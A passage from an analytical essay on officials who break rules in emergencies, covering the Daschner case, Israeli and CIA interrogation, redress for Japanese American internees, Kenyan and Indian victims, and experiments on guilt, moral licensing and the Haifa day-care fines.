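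The court did not decide how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway, or whether people might have to give up their lives if an attack threatened to destroy the whole community and its legal order. Walzer's later rule on supreme emergency would allow an exception in roughly the second situation.

In March 2006, Defence Minister Franz Josef Jung said that he would give the order, relying on an emergency power beyond any statute. He repeated this in September 2007, as DW's *Breach of Constitution?* (2007) reported. Burkhard Hirsch, a liberal politician, said that no minister in the history of the Federal Republic had ever openly declared that he would ignore the court and order a crime. Jung had the "full support" of a defence expert from his own party.

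Jung also said that he and the air force leadership had arranged that only pilots who would obey such an order would fly. The government later denied to parliament that anyone had questioned the pilots about this, and said that the minister gave only lawful orders, according to the Bundestag's *Haltung der Bundesregierung zum Abschuss bedrohlicher Flugzeuge* (2008) ("The Government's Position on Shooting Down Threatening Aircraft").

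Jung was unusually open about an order he had not yet given, which is much easier than confessing to one afterwards. He also claimed that the emergency would entitle him to give the order, whereas Gross wants officials to admit that they have no such right. If he did select the pilots in advance, he was planning for what should have been a desperate exception. He remained defence minister until 2009 and never had to make the decision. Theatre audiences have since voted on the case of a fictional pilot who did.

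### How Israel used the defence

In 1987 an Israeli commission led by Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, investigated Israel's security service, the Shin Bet. It found that interrogators had used physical pressure on suspects for years and had lied about it in court. The commission wanted the lying to end, but it recommended against prosecuting the interrogators. It reasoned that necessity, a defence for individuals, could cover "a moderate measure of physical pressure", and a secret part of its report set out the methods that the whole agency could use.

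The Supreme Court ruled in September 1999 that the agency had no authority to shake prisoners violently, tie them in painful positions or keep them awake to break them. The judges explained that necessity concerns one person's reaction to an unforeseen emergency, so it can't give officials a general power. But an interrogator could still plead necessity if prosecutors charged him. The danger would not have to be immediate, since a bomb due to explode in several days or even weeks might be enough. The judges added that the attorney general could set out in advance when he would not prosecute.

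Without that last point, the ruling would be close to Gross's model. But attorneys general did issue guidelines. In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), a Palestinian who said interrogators had tortured him asked the Supreme Court to cancel the guidelines and order a criminal investigation. He argued that the guidelines unlawfully gave interrogators permission. The court dismissed his petition, as it had dismissed a similar one from As'ad Abu Ghosh the year before. In 2012 it had also upheld the procedure for handling complaints, although nearly 600 complaints had led to no investigations, according to +972 Magazine.

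Peter Vedel Kessing, a member of the UN Committee against Torture, told Israeli officials in November 2025 that he understood two of these rulings to mean that interrogators may face prosecution for torture, but not for cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment when there is a real and substantial threat to life. He also asked how more than 1,450 complaints over two decades could have led to no indictments, according to UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee against Torture Commend Israel's Initiative* (2025). A 2026 statement from the UN human rights office, OHCHR, gives a higher total for complaints against Israel's intelligence services. Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *Israeli human rights groups tell UN that Israel increased use of torture* gives figures for the army and prison service.

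| Agency | Complaints | Criminal investigations | Indictments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel Security Agency, 2001–2022 | More than 1,450 | 3 | None | UN Geneva |
| Intelligence services, latest total | 1,680 | Not given | None | OHCHR |
| Army | Not given | 58, including 44 into deaths | From 2 investigations | Jews for Justice for Palestinians |
| Prison Service | Not given | 36 | From 6 investigations | Jews for Justice for Palestinians |

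The first two totals probably overlap. Complaints can be false, but even if nine in ten of the 1,450 complaints were false, about 145 true ones would have led to no indictment.

Israel denies that it tortures people systematically. In its *Sixth periodic report submitted by Israel under article 19 of the Convention* (2021), it told the UN that the necessity defence arose in only a "minute percentage" of the agency's interrogations of terrorism suspects. If so, the defence can't by itself explain why so many complaints failed. According to Expatica, Israel told an earlier UN hearing that no investigation into complaints from 2006 to 2009 had led to charges, and took this as evidence that no ill-treatment had occurred. That would follow only if the investigators were likely to find ill-treatment where it existed. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel (2019) reported that complaints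 took an average of 39 months to handle and that nobody recorded the interrogations, which left the prisoner's word against the interrogator's. Cameras have sent live video to an outside control room since 2018, but without a recording this is little help to someone investigating a complaint years later.

Israel's security agency, the Shin Bet, detained Samer al-Arbeed in 2019 on suspicion of involvement in a bombing, and he was in hospital within days. The attorney general closed the investigation into his interrogation in January 2021. UN experts protested that he had received no redress (UN, 2021).

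So the defence seems to have become something like advance permission. Legally, interrogators still act at their own risk, but they have guidelines on when prosecutors will excuse them, and prosecutors have rarely acted against them. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel (2024), which brought the 1999 case, calls this "de-facto legalization". Outsiders can't check how far the permission extends because the agency's rules are secret. In 2025 the UN committee objected that Israel still allowed undisclosed "special means" in interrogations, according to Scoop's *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel*.

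### The CIA's secret prisons

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report found that interrogators had used what the agency called enhanced techniques on at least 39 of them. These included keeping prisoners awake for days, slamming them against walls and, in at least three cases, waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the agency's own standard for detention.

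The report also shows that CIA lawyers thought about prosecution before the programme began. In a draft memorandum of November 2001, they cited Israel's example and suggested that officers who tortured prisoners to save many lives might plead necessity. In July 2002 they drafted a letter asking the attorney general to promise not to prosecute anyone for interrogating the captive Abu Zubaydah. The Justice Department gave them legal opinions instead. Jay Bybee signed two on August 1, 2002, approving ten techniques and arguing that necessity or self-defence might justify an interrogator even if he broke the law against torture. The department used necessity to reassure officials before they acted, although Israel's judges had refused to let it authorize interrogations in advance.

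The legal opinions protected almost everyone involved in the CIA's secret interrogation programme. Congress passed laws in 2005 and 2006 that strengthened the defence of officials who had relied on legal advice in good faith. President Barack Obama banned the programme's techniques in January 2009, but his administration decided not to prosecute interrogators who had kept to the advice. A prosecutor, John Durham, reviewed the treatment of 101 detainees, opened full investigations into two deaths, and closed both in 2012 without charging anyone. David Passaro, a CIA contractor, went to prison for beating an Afghan prisoner who later died, but he had worked at an army base outside the programme.

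Justice Department ethics investigators found that Bybee and John Yoo, who had drafted much of the advice, had committed professional misconduct. In 2010 a senior official downgraded the finding to poor judgement. By then Bybee was a federal appeals judge and Yoo was a law professor. Gina Haspel, who had run a secret prison in Thailand, became director of the CIA in 2018.

The prisoners had much less success. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had mistaken for somebody else, spent about four months in its custody. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it might reveal state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights later ordered Macedonia, which had handed him over, to pay him €60,000. Two other former prisoners and the family of Gul Rahman, who died in a CIA prison in 2002, sued the two psychologists who had designed the programme. The psychologists settled in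 2017 on undisclosed terms.

In 2014, President Obama admitted that "we tortured some folks", but he also warned Americans not to be too sanctimonious about people who had worked under enormous pressure. He had not ordered the torture himself, and he attached no penalty to the admission.

### What the cases show about deterrence

Germany has had no well-known repeat of the Daschner case, but this is weak evidence that his conviction deterred other police, because they seldom hold a kidnapper whose victim might still be alive. Suppose two such cases arose in the twenty years after his, and that the conviction deterred nobody, so that a police chief had a 50% chance of threatening the kidnapper in each. There would be a 25% chance of no threat in either case.

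Daschner's honesty helped both to convict him and to reduce his sentence. Dismissing every officer convicted of ill-treatment, as the European court prefers, would leave less room to reward such honesty.

Israel's figures fit the idea that officials who expect no punishment won't be deterred, but they don't prove it. Israel has had no period of regular prosecutions for comparison, and the war that began in October 2023 changed much besides the chance of prosecution. Allegations rose sharply, and the UN committee expressed concern about reports of "a de facto State policy" of torture, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Concluding Observations on Albania, Argentina, Bahrain and Israel* (2025).

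The CIA provides the best evidence that the fear of prosecution affects officials. Its leaders suspended the enhanced interrogation techniques in 2004 and again at the end of 2005, when they were no longer sure of their legal protection. Both times they went back to the government's lawyers, and the interrogations later resumed. The risk of prosecution made them stop, but it seems to have led them to seek better legal cover more than better evidence that the techniques were necessary.

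Daschner's heads of department had no such protection, and no German court had yet ruled on a case like theirs. They refused his order three times, perhaps because they feared prosecution, thought it was wrong or expected ordinary questioning to work. He got his way only by finding a detective who would obey.

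## Redress after emergencies, and whether it prevents repetition

A court can convict an official without deciding who should pay for the harm he did. Under American law, who should pay depends on whether he was protecting himself or the public.

In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* had just unloaded at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves beat it against the dock, causing $500 of damage to the dock. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (O'Brien, 1910), the state's supreme court agreed that staying was prudent but made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Lawyers call this private necessity, and the result matches Feinberg's view of the hiker who breaks into a cabin.

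O'Brien assumed that a government that took property in an emergency would also have to pay for it. The US Supreme Court ruled otherwise in *United States v. Caltex, Inc.* (1952), a case about oil terminals in Manila. The US Army blew up the terminals in December 1941, as Japanese forces closed in on the city, to keep them from the enemy. The government paid the oil companies for fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals, and the Court held by seven votes to two that it owed nothing more. Chief Justice Vinson relied on the old doctrine of public necessity, which lets officials pull down a few houses to save a city from fire without paying the owners. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought the public should bear the loss.

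The usual defence of the doctrine is that officials who fear a large bill will hesitate. American judges used to tell the story that the lord mayor of London let the fire of 1666 spread because he feared being sued for the houses he needed to demolish. That is a reason to protect the mayor from lawsuits, but the city could still have paid the owners. It seems odd that a city can leave the cost of its rescue with a few householders when a shipowner has to pay for the damage done in saving one ship.

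German law starts from the opposite principle. The Prussian legal code of 1794 required the state to compensate people whom it forced to sacrifice their rights for the common good, and German judges still apply this rule. The claimant must have made a special sacrifice, one that the law doesn't demand of everybody. In 1953 the Federal Court of Justice applied the rule to injuries from compulsory smallpox vaccination. In 2017 it held that a man could claim money for his pain after police reasonably but wrongly took him for a suspect and injured him. Neither claimant had to show that officials had acted unlawfully. The 400 people detained to stop a plot would have a strong claim under this rule, but a shopkeeper who lost trade in a nationwide curfew probably would not.

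### The internment of Japanese Americans

On February 19, 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the army to remove anyone it chose from designated areas. The army used this power to remove everyone of Japanese descent from the West Coast. The government then held about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, in guarded camps without reviewing their cases individually.

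In 1980 Congress set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians. In *Personal Justice Denied* (1983), the commission concluded that military necessity had not justified the policy. It found no documented act of sabotage or espionage by any Japanese American or resident Japanese alien on the West Coast, and it blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

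The commission had explained in an earlier report that General John DeWitt, who recommended the removal, took the lack of sabotage as a sign that the saboteurs were organized and waiting. By that reasoning, no evidence could have cleared anyone. The FBI and naval intelligence had advised the government to do no more than watch or investigate suspicious individuals.

By the spring of 1943, the army's leaders had concluded that military needs no longer justified keeping loyal people away from the coast. In May 1944 the cabinet heard a recommendation to let them return, but Roosevelt's government waited until after the November election. The commission found no plausible security reason for the delay, which kept most of the prisoners in the camps for another eighteen months.

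Congress first offered compensation in 1948. It allowed claims for lost property but not for lost income or suffering, and it required elaborate proof from people who had left home with only what they could carry. The government paid about $37 million. The commission estimated the uncompensated losses at $810 million to $2 billion in 1983 prices, or roughly $6,750 to $16,700 per prisoner.

On August 10, 1988, President Ronald Reagan signed the Civil Liberties Act, in which Congress apologized on behalf of the nation and promised $20,000 to each survivor. Congress made the payments an entitlement only in November 1989, and they were due to begin in October 1990 (Sayler, 1990, *Redress for Japanese Americans Under the Civil Liberties Act of 1988*). The government paid the oldest first. One of them, Teru Noda, was 100 and had spent three years in a desert camp (Lee, *Apology, Payment 48 Years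 in Making*), so her cheque came to about $18 for each day she was held.

The $20,000 paid in 1990 was worth about $15,000 in 1983 prices. This roughly covered an average prisoner's lost income and property, and left little to compensate for the loss of freedom.

The redress office eventually paid 82,219 people more than $1.6 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Ten Year Program to Compensate Japanese Americans Interned During World War II* (1999). Officials had expected to find only about 60,000 survivors. Former officials told Nikkei for Civil Rights & Redress' *Banner Fall 2002* (2002) that only 71,946 of the payments went to people from the main camps. Others went to people who had left the coast before the army could remove them, for example. If the main camps held about 120,000 people, some 40% of them got nothing, mostly because they had died before Reagan signed the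 law. If a survivor died after that date, close relatives could inherit the payment.

The law also left out most of the people of Japanese descent whom the United States had brought from Latin America and interned, since they had been neither citizens nor permanent residents. They had to sue, and under a settlement 645 of them received an apology and $5,000 each, a quarter of what the law paid other internees.

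The internment is a poor example of dirty hands because nothing justified it. The treatment of the Aleuts, the native people of islands off Alaska, is a better example. After Japanese troops captured two of the islands, the military moved about 900 Aleuts to safety, a decision the commission considered rational. But officials had made no plans to look after them and housed them in old canneries and mining camps, where about a tenth died, while American servicemen vandalized their homes. The commission proposed $5,000 for each survivor, and Congress raised this to $12,000. But the government was paying mainly for its neglect and for lost property. It might have paid nothing for a well-run evacuation whose only harm was keeping the Aleuts from home for two or three years.

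### Kenya

Britain took even longer to pay Kenyans who had suffered torture in detention camps. The colonial government declared an emergency to fight the Mau Mau rebellion, which lasted from October 1952 to January 1960. Victims had little chance to sue soon afterwards. 1 Crown Office Row's *Four members of One Crown Office Row appear* (2012) cites a ban on discussing the Mau Mau in Kenya, which lasted until 2003, the claimants' poverty, and the difficulty of talking about what had happened to them. In 2012 a High Court judge let three elderly claimants proceed despite the usual time limit because he thought the surviving documents and witnesses made a fair trial possible.

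The documents included files that the Foreign Office had kept in a government store for decades and acknowledged only in 2011, after the claimants sued. Colonial officials had destroyed many others before independence.

The government had planned to appeal, but it settled in June 2013. In his *Statement to Parliament on settlement of Mau Mau claims*, the foreign secretary William Hague promised to pay £19.9 million, including legal costs, for 5,228 claimants and to support a memorial in Nairobi. *Hague to express 'sincere regret' over Mau Mau uprising* (Morris and Smith, 2013) reported that each claimant could expect about £2,600, or five times the average annual income in Kenya. Hague condemned the torture and expressed sincere regret, but The Independent reported that he did not accept liability and, on legal advice, did not apologize. A minister told the House of Lords that the money was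 an out-of-court settlement, "not compensation agreed" (Hansard, 2013).

That settlement gave victims money without the admission of guilt that Walzer thought a wrongdoer owed. It also helped only those who had joined the first group of claims. Another 40,000 Kenyans sued in *Kimathi and Others v Foreign & Commonwealth Office*, and all lost because too much time had passed, according to 12 KBW (2019). In the first of these cases to reach a verdict, the judge found that "there cannot now be a fair trial", as quoted by 39 Essex Chambers (2018), whose barristers acted for the government. Some of the 40,000 claims may have been weak, but the ruling left most of them unexamined.

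In 2021 Parliament made it even harder to bring late claims over the armed forces' operations abroad. Judges can no longer extend the time limit for injury claims beyond six years, as the judge did for the three Kenyans, although victims who learn of their injury late get an extra year. Someone tortured by British soldiers overseas in future might therefore have less chance of redress than the Kenyans had.

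### India

In June 1975, two weeks after a court overturned her election to parliament, India's Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had an emergency declared on the grounds of "internal disturbance". Her government censored the press and detained about 110,000 people without trial. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled by four to one that detainees could not ask judges to release them, even if their detention was unlawful. Officials also pursued sterilization targets, often by force, and doctors sterilized more than ten million people in two years.

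Gandhi lost the election of March 1977. The new government appointed a commission under J. C. Shah, a former chief justice, who documented the arrests and at least 1,700 deaths linked to sterilization. But prosecutions of Gandhi and her associates collapsed after she returned to power in January 1980. India never set up a national programme to find and compensate people whom officials had forcibly sterilized. Some states later gave pensions to former political detainees, but these seem more like rewards for supporters than redress for a wrong, because they came mostly from parties whose members Gandhi had jailed, and some governments run by her own party stopped them.

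In 1978, however, India's Parliament passed a constitutional amendment that replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency. The amendment also required two thirds of those voting in each house to approve any emergency within a month and renew it every six months, and it prevented governments from suspending the right to life and personal liberty. No government has declared a national emergency since.

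This record is encouraging but not conclusive. India had used the old power against a supposed internal threat once in 25 years. If that was the normal rate, there would still be about a 14% chance of no such emergency in the 49 years after 1977. Voters had also shown they would punish a government for declaring one. In 1980 Gandhi's new government introduced a law that lets officials detain people for up to a year without trial, so milder forms of the same abuse have remained possible.

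### Did the apology change what later leaders did?

The Civil Liberties Act's stated aims, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4201. Purposes*, include discouraging similar injustices and paying for public education about the internment, as well as compensating the prisoners. But so many survivors came forward that the payments used up almost all the money, and the education fund received only about $5 million.

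The courts were slow to abandon *Korematsu*, the 1944 decision that upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. In 1983 a federal judge cancelled Fred Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that the government had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court disowned the decision only in 2018, when Chief Justice John Roberts called it "gravely wrong the day it was decided" in an opinion upholding President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority was using the same dangerous logic. The two policies were very different, since the travel ban imprisoned no citizens, but in both cases the judges trusted a president's claims about security.

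The memory of the internment may have helped prevent a repetition after September 11, 2001. Norman Mineta, then transportation secretary, had been interned as a boy and had worked for redress in Congress. By his account, President George W. Bush told the cabinet that what had happened to Mineta in 1942 must not happen again. The government did not intern Arab or Muslim Americans as a group, but it detained 762 foreigners on immigration charges in connection with its investigation of the attacks and held many of them for months before clearing them.

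A harder test came on March 14, 2025, when Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president detain and remove citizens of an enemy country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". Earlier governments had used it three times, most recently to intern Japanese, German and Italian nationals in the Second World War. Trump applied it to Venezuelans whom officials accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. According to *Will Trump Administration Officials Be Held Accountable for Defying a Court Order?* (Ansari and Meraji, 2026), planes took more than 100 of them towards a brutal prison in El Salvador the next day, before they had a chance to challenge the accusation. A judge ordered the government to stop, but it did not turn the planes around. CBS News reported that many of the men had no criminal record, and that many later went to Venezuela in a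 prisoner exchange.

As in 1942, officials claimed an emergency, judged people as members of a group and acted without individual hearings. But the courts behaved very differently. Within about five weeks the Supreme Court had required notice and a chance to go to court, and had blocked further removals of one group of detainees in Texas. According to Vladeck's *The End of the Alien Enemies*, the government is not known to have removed anyone under the Act since March 15, 2025.

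Judges have not settled whether Trump's use of the Act was lawful. Two of the three judges on an appeal panel ruled in September 2025 that it wasn't, but the full court set their decision aside. Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, dismissed the case in August 2026 because the government had used ordinary immigration law to remove the three men who brought it. Vladeck points out that the dismissal leaves a later president free to try the same theory again. At the end of September 2026, the courts were still considering whether officials could face contempt charges over the flights.

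Redress had failed only in part, because the rules had changed for citizens but not for foreigners. In 1971, partly because Japanese Americans campaigned for it, Congress barred the government from detaining citizens without an act of Congress. It left the Alien Enemies Act unchanged, both then and in 1988. The Supreme Court's disavowal of *Korematsu* also left intact *Ludecke v. Watkins*, a 1948 decision that gave presidents wide discretion under the Alien Enemies Act. Government lawyers relied on that decision in 2025.

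### Prosecutions and later repression

In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (2010), the political scientists Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink tested whether holding officials to account usually prevents later abuses. They compared torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment between 1980 and 2004 in 100 countries that had become more democratic, come out of civil war or gained independence. Countries that prosecuted officials for such abuses had less repression afterwards than countries that didn't, and trials in neighbouring countries seemed to help too. Truth commissions, which investigate but can't punish, were also associated with less repression, so fear of prison probably wasn't the only reason.

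Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter found less encouraging results in *The Justice Balance* (2010). In their data, trials alone made no clear difference to human rights, and truth commissions alone were associated with worse results. They found improvements where countries combined trials with amnesties. Researchers from both groups later collaborated on *Behind Bars and Bargains* (2019), which linked trials to better protection from abuses such as torture and killing, and amnesties to stronger civil and political rights. The Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools project, which grew out of this research, has extended the records to 2020 and also covers reparations.

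The main difficulty is that governments choose whether to prosecute. A government that can put generals on trial has probably already broken the army's power, and that alone could reduce torture. The researchers adjust for democracy, wealth and past conflict, but nobody can measure precisely how weak the old rulers were. The effect of payments is also hard to isolate, because governments that compensate victims often hold trials or inquiries too. Most of the officials in these studies served dictatorships or fought in civil wars, and punishment that deters a secret policeman from torturing dissidents may not deter a minister who believes she is saving a city.

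### What repair has needed

| | Japanese Americans | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the victims | The government, using wartime records | The claimants' lawyers | Nobody, in most cases |
| Independent body | A commission set up by Congress | None, though a court case brought out hidden files | A commission under a former chief justice |
| Money | $20,000 each for about 82,000 people | About £2,600 each for 5,228 people | Pensions for some detainees in some states |
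| Admission | A full apology | Regret, but no liability | The inquiry's findings, under a government that soon fell |
| Changed rule | Protection for citizens only | None as part of the settlement | Much stricter conditions for an emergency |

The measures that help victims differ from those that protect other people later. American survivors did best because the government had lists of their names and took responsibility for finding them, as the commission had recommended. By the end, officials had accounted for almost 99% of those they thought eligible. Kenyan survivors had to find lawyers and prove their own cases sixty years later. India did least for its victims but made the strongest change to the rule, and it is the only one of the three that can show its governments have stopped using a specific power.

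An independent inquiry seems to matter both for redress and for preventing repetition. In 1943, General John DeWitt reported that his own removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast had been necessary. It took an inquiry with access to the files and no stake in his reputation to establish that it wasn't. Its findings supported both the payments and the apology. An inquiry can't do this if officials have burned the files, as British colonial officials did in Kenya.

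Canada's emergency law deals with some of these problems by promising compensation and an inquiry before anyone knows who the victims will be. A country could go a little further and require officials to record each detainee's name, reason for detention and release date, and to file a copy with a court each week. Nobody would then have to search for the detainees forty years later, and keeping the records for 400 people held for 60 days would take a clerk a few hours a week.

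## Experiments on guilt, penalties and repeated wrongdoing

Court records and comparisons between countries rarely show what officials felt after breaking a rule, or what they would have done next if nobody had punished them. Psychologists and economists can study both more closely in people they can question, pay or randomly assign to groups. Their subjects have included jail inmates, parents of small children and many students, none of whom were trying to prevent a disaster.

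### Guilt and reoffending

If guilt restrains leaders, as Walzer hoped, people who feel more of it should do wrong less often afterwards. Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, tested this on 476 jail inmates. They measured how prone each inmate was to guilt, shame and blaming others soon after the inmate arrived. They interviewed 332 of the inmates a year after release and checked arrest records for 446.

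Psychologists usually distinguish guilt about something you did from shame about the kind of person you are. In one study of inmates, those who were prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in their first year after release. Inmates who felt ashamed and blamed other people were more likely to return to crime, while those who felt ashamed without blaming others were less likely to return to jail, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*. Inmates' answers to questions about wanting to hide accounted for most of this pattern.

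The result supports the claim that guilt makes people less likely to repeat a wrong, but the researchers only observed the inmates. Those prone to guilt may also have had steadier families or better job prospects, which could explain the difference. The same problem affects a finding cited in *A Mediation Moderation Model between Self-Evaluative Emotions and Relapse Rate*, that people prone to guilt used less alcohol and other drugs as young adults. Tangney's team also measured a general tendency to feel guilty, rather than guilt about a particular crime, so the study is more useful to voters choosing a leader than for predicting how guilt will affect a leader who has already ordered torture.

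A bigger difference between the inmates and Walzer's leader is how they judge their own decisions. A burglar who feels guilty usually thinks he shouldn't have broken in, so his guilt gives him a reason not to do it again. Walzer's leader thinks he should have given the order. His guilt might make him search harder for an alternative in the next emergency, but it gives him no reason to decide differently if he can't find one.

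Among inmates who felt ashamed, blaming others was associated with more crime. A leader could easily blame others too, by telling himself that the bombers made him do it.

### Guilt and amends

*Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* points out that guilt can lead people either to repair the harm or to punish themselves. Weber's politician suffers for the rest of his life but does nothing for the person he wronged.

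The way people remember a misdeed may affect what they do next. The psychologists Conway and Peetz asked people to recall immoral things they had done. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* reports that those who thought about the act in specific terms tended to make up for it, for instance by helping someone, while those who thought about it in abstract terms tended to act consistently with it by behaving badly again. If this applies to leaders, an inquiry that makes a minister go through what the interrogators did, hour by hour, should do more to prompt amends than a speech about the burdens of office. But the finding doesn't show how people behave after they have been penalized for a wrong.

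Trials of restorative justice come closer to testing that. An offender meets the victim, hears what harm the crime did and usually discusses how to make amends. In 2013 the criminologist Heather Strang and colleagues reviewed ten randomized trials of such meetings. Offenders assigned to a meeting committed modestly fewer crimes over the next two years than those who were not.

These results are evidence against the claim that a penalty makes the next breach easier, at least when the penalty includes facing the victim. The meetings combined apology with several other things, so the trials can't show what an apology achieves by itself. They also can't show what happens when someone apologises under pressure, because all the offenders had agreed beforehand to take part. The results may not apply to a prime minister who apologises in parliament but never meets the man he had ordered to be tortured.

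### Credit for good deeds

People who expect penance to encourage further wrongdoing often cite research on moral licensing, the proposed tendency to allow oneself something bad after doing something good. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller began this research with experiments published in 2001, which *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail.

In one experiment, participants judged five statements about women. Some saw blatantly sexist versions, such as the claim that most women are better off at home with their children, and others saw milder ones. Everyone then read about a job selling cement to builders and said whether it would suit a man or a woman better. Men who had the chance to reject the blatant statements favoured a man for the job much more strongly than men who had seen the milder ones, presumably because they felt they had already shown they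 weren't sexist. Women's answers were almost the same whichever version they had seen.

In another experiment, participants chose among five job applicants, one of whom was clearly the best. If the best applicant was a woman or a Black man, participants later showed a stronger preference for men or for white people when they considered a different job.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues pooled the experiments available at the time and found an average effect of 0.31. This is the difference between the average behavior of people who did a good deed and people who didn't, divided by the usual spread between people. With an effect of that size, about 62% of people who did a good deed will behave worse than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

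Estimates have mostly fallen since then. Rotella, Jung and colleagues review the later figures in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025). Published experiments, taken together, exaggerate the effect because researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect. Kuper and Bott corrected for this bias in 2019 by two methods, which gave 0.18 and −0.05. Ferguson and colleagues put the effect at 0.11 in 2024, which would mean that about 54% behave worse than average instead of 50%.

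Careful repeats of the original experiments have also found little or no licensing. Many laboratories jointly repeated the experiment on sexist statements and found an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.87 for men in the original. Xiao and colleagues committed in advance to a method and an analysis, then repeated the job applicant experiment online with 932 Americans. The chance to choose a Black applicant made almost no difference to later racial preferences, and people given the chance to choose a woman were less likely to favour men afterwards, which is the opposite of licensing. Other researchers had reported that people cheat more after buying environmentally friendly products, but a larger repeat found no such effect.

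Rotella and colleagues think they can explain the failed replications. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found an effect size of 0.65 when people knew that others would see what they did, but only 0.13 when nobody was watching. After a correction for publication bias, these figures fell to 0.51 and roughly zero. Many of the failed replications took place online, where participants are alone. Perhaps people do good deeds to build a reputation, and then feel able to do something that might damage it a little.

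This is plausible, but only 546 of the participants were clearly being observed, and the corrected figure for them could be between zero and 0.79. If it holds up, it matters for politicians, who do much of their work in front of an audience.

Even a large licensing effect would bear only indirectly on penance, because licensing starts with a good deed and penance follows a bad one. Some psychologists compare licensing to a bank account, in which good deeds are deposits and bad ones are withdrawals. Suppose that ordering torture withdraws 100 units from a leader's account and his penance deposits 100. His balance is then back where it was before the order, with no surplus to draw on for a second one. He would have a surplus only if people gave him more credit than the penance deserved, say 150 units because they admired his courage in confessing.

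Other psychologists think good deeds work more like credentials, changing how people interpret what somebody does next. This is closer to Hall's worry about noble martyrs. A leader who has apologized movingly has shown how seriously he takes the rule against torture, so the public may assume his next order to torture was another agonizing necessity. Rotella and colleagues included only experiments that started with a good deed, so their figures can't show whether an apology for a bad deed has this effect.

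### A fine at the day-care centre

Economists have a better-known reason to worry about penalties. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents arrived late, a teacher had to wait with their children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, these centres dropped the fine without explanation.

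The fine was supposed to make parents more punctual. The averages below, calculated from the published counts, show what happened instead.

| Late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres without one | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The ten-shekel fine was about what a babysitter charged for 30 to 40 minutes, and few parents had ever come more than half an hour late. One explanation is that parents used to feel bad about keeping the teacher waiting and now felt that they were buying a service. If so, paying had replaced guilt, as critics of penance fear. The parents seem to have felt that the fine settled their debt to the teacher, even though the owner kept the money and the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra.

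Gneezy and Rustichini preferred an explanation based on what the parents knew. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents who were often late couldn't be sure what would happen, and the centre might even have expelled their child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst they had to fear was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the centres dropped the fine. Gross's model depends on officials' uncertainty for a similar reason, since a penalty that might be severe can deter people better than a small, certain one.

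*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks, this time recording each family separately. Late arrivals again increased under the fine and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before.

One team did not reproduce the Haifa result in an online survey that described a similar day-care centre and asked people how they would behave. Respondents said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and would go back to their old habits once it ended. Questions about honesty on tax returns produced the same pattern, and the team found very little sign that fines replaced people's moral reasons. A survey is a weak test of this, because people may not foresee that they will stop feeling guilty. Still, the evidence that a fine can increase wrongdoing comes mainly from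 twenty day-care centres and one pair of researchers.

The daycare study is also evidence only about small penalties. Gneezy and Rustichini thought it easy to imagine that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late at all. The Frankfurt court's suspended fines for the officers who threatened Gäfgen were closer to the study's 10-shekel fine. Every police officer in Germany could learn from them roughly how small the penalty for such a threat would be. A rule that any leader who orders torture must leave office would also set the penalty in advance, but few leaders would consider it small.

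### Lies that grow

Tillyris expects politicians to get used to doing wrong. Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, looked for something like this in the laboratory. They showed 55 people pictures of glass jars full of pennies and asked them to advise a partner on how much money each jar held. The partner was secretly working for the experimenters. In some rounds, participants earned more if the partner guessed too high, and the partner seemed not to know this.

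Over 60 rounds, participants exaggerated more and more when they gained by it, whether their partner lost or also gained. In a second experiment with 25 people, lies that helped only the partner, at no loss to the liar, did not grow.

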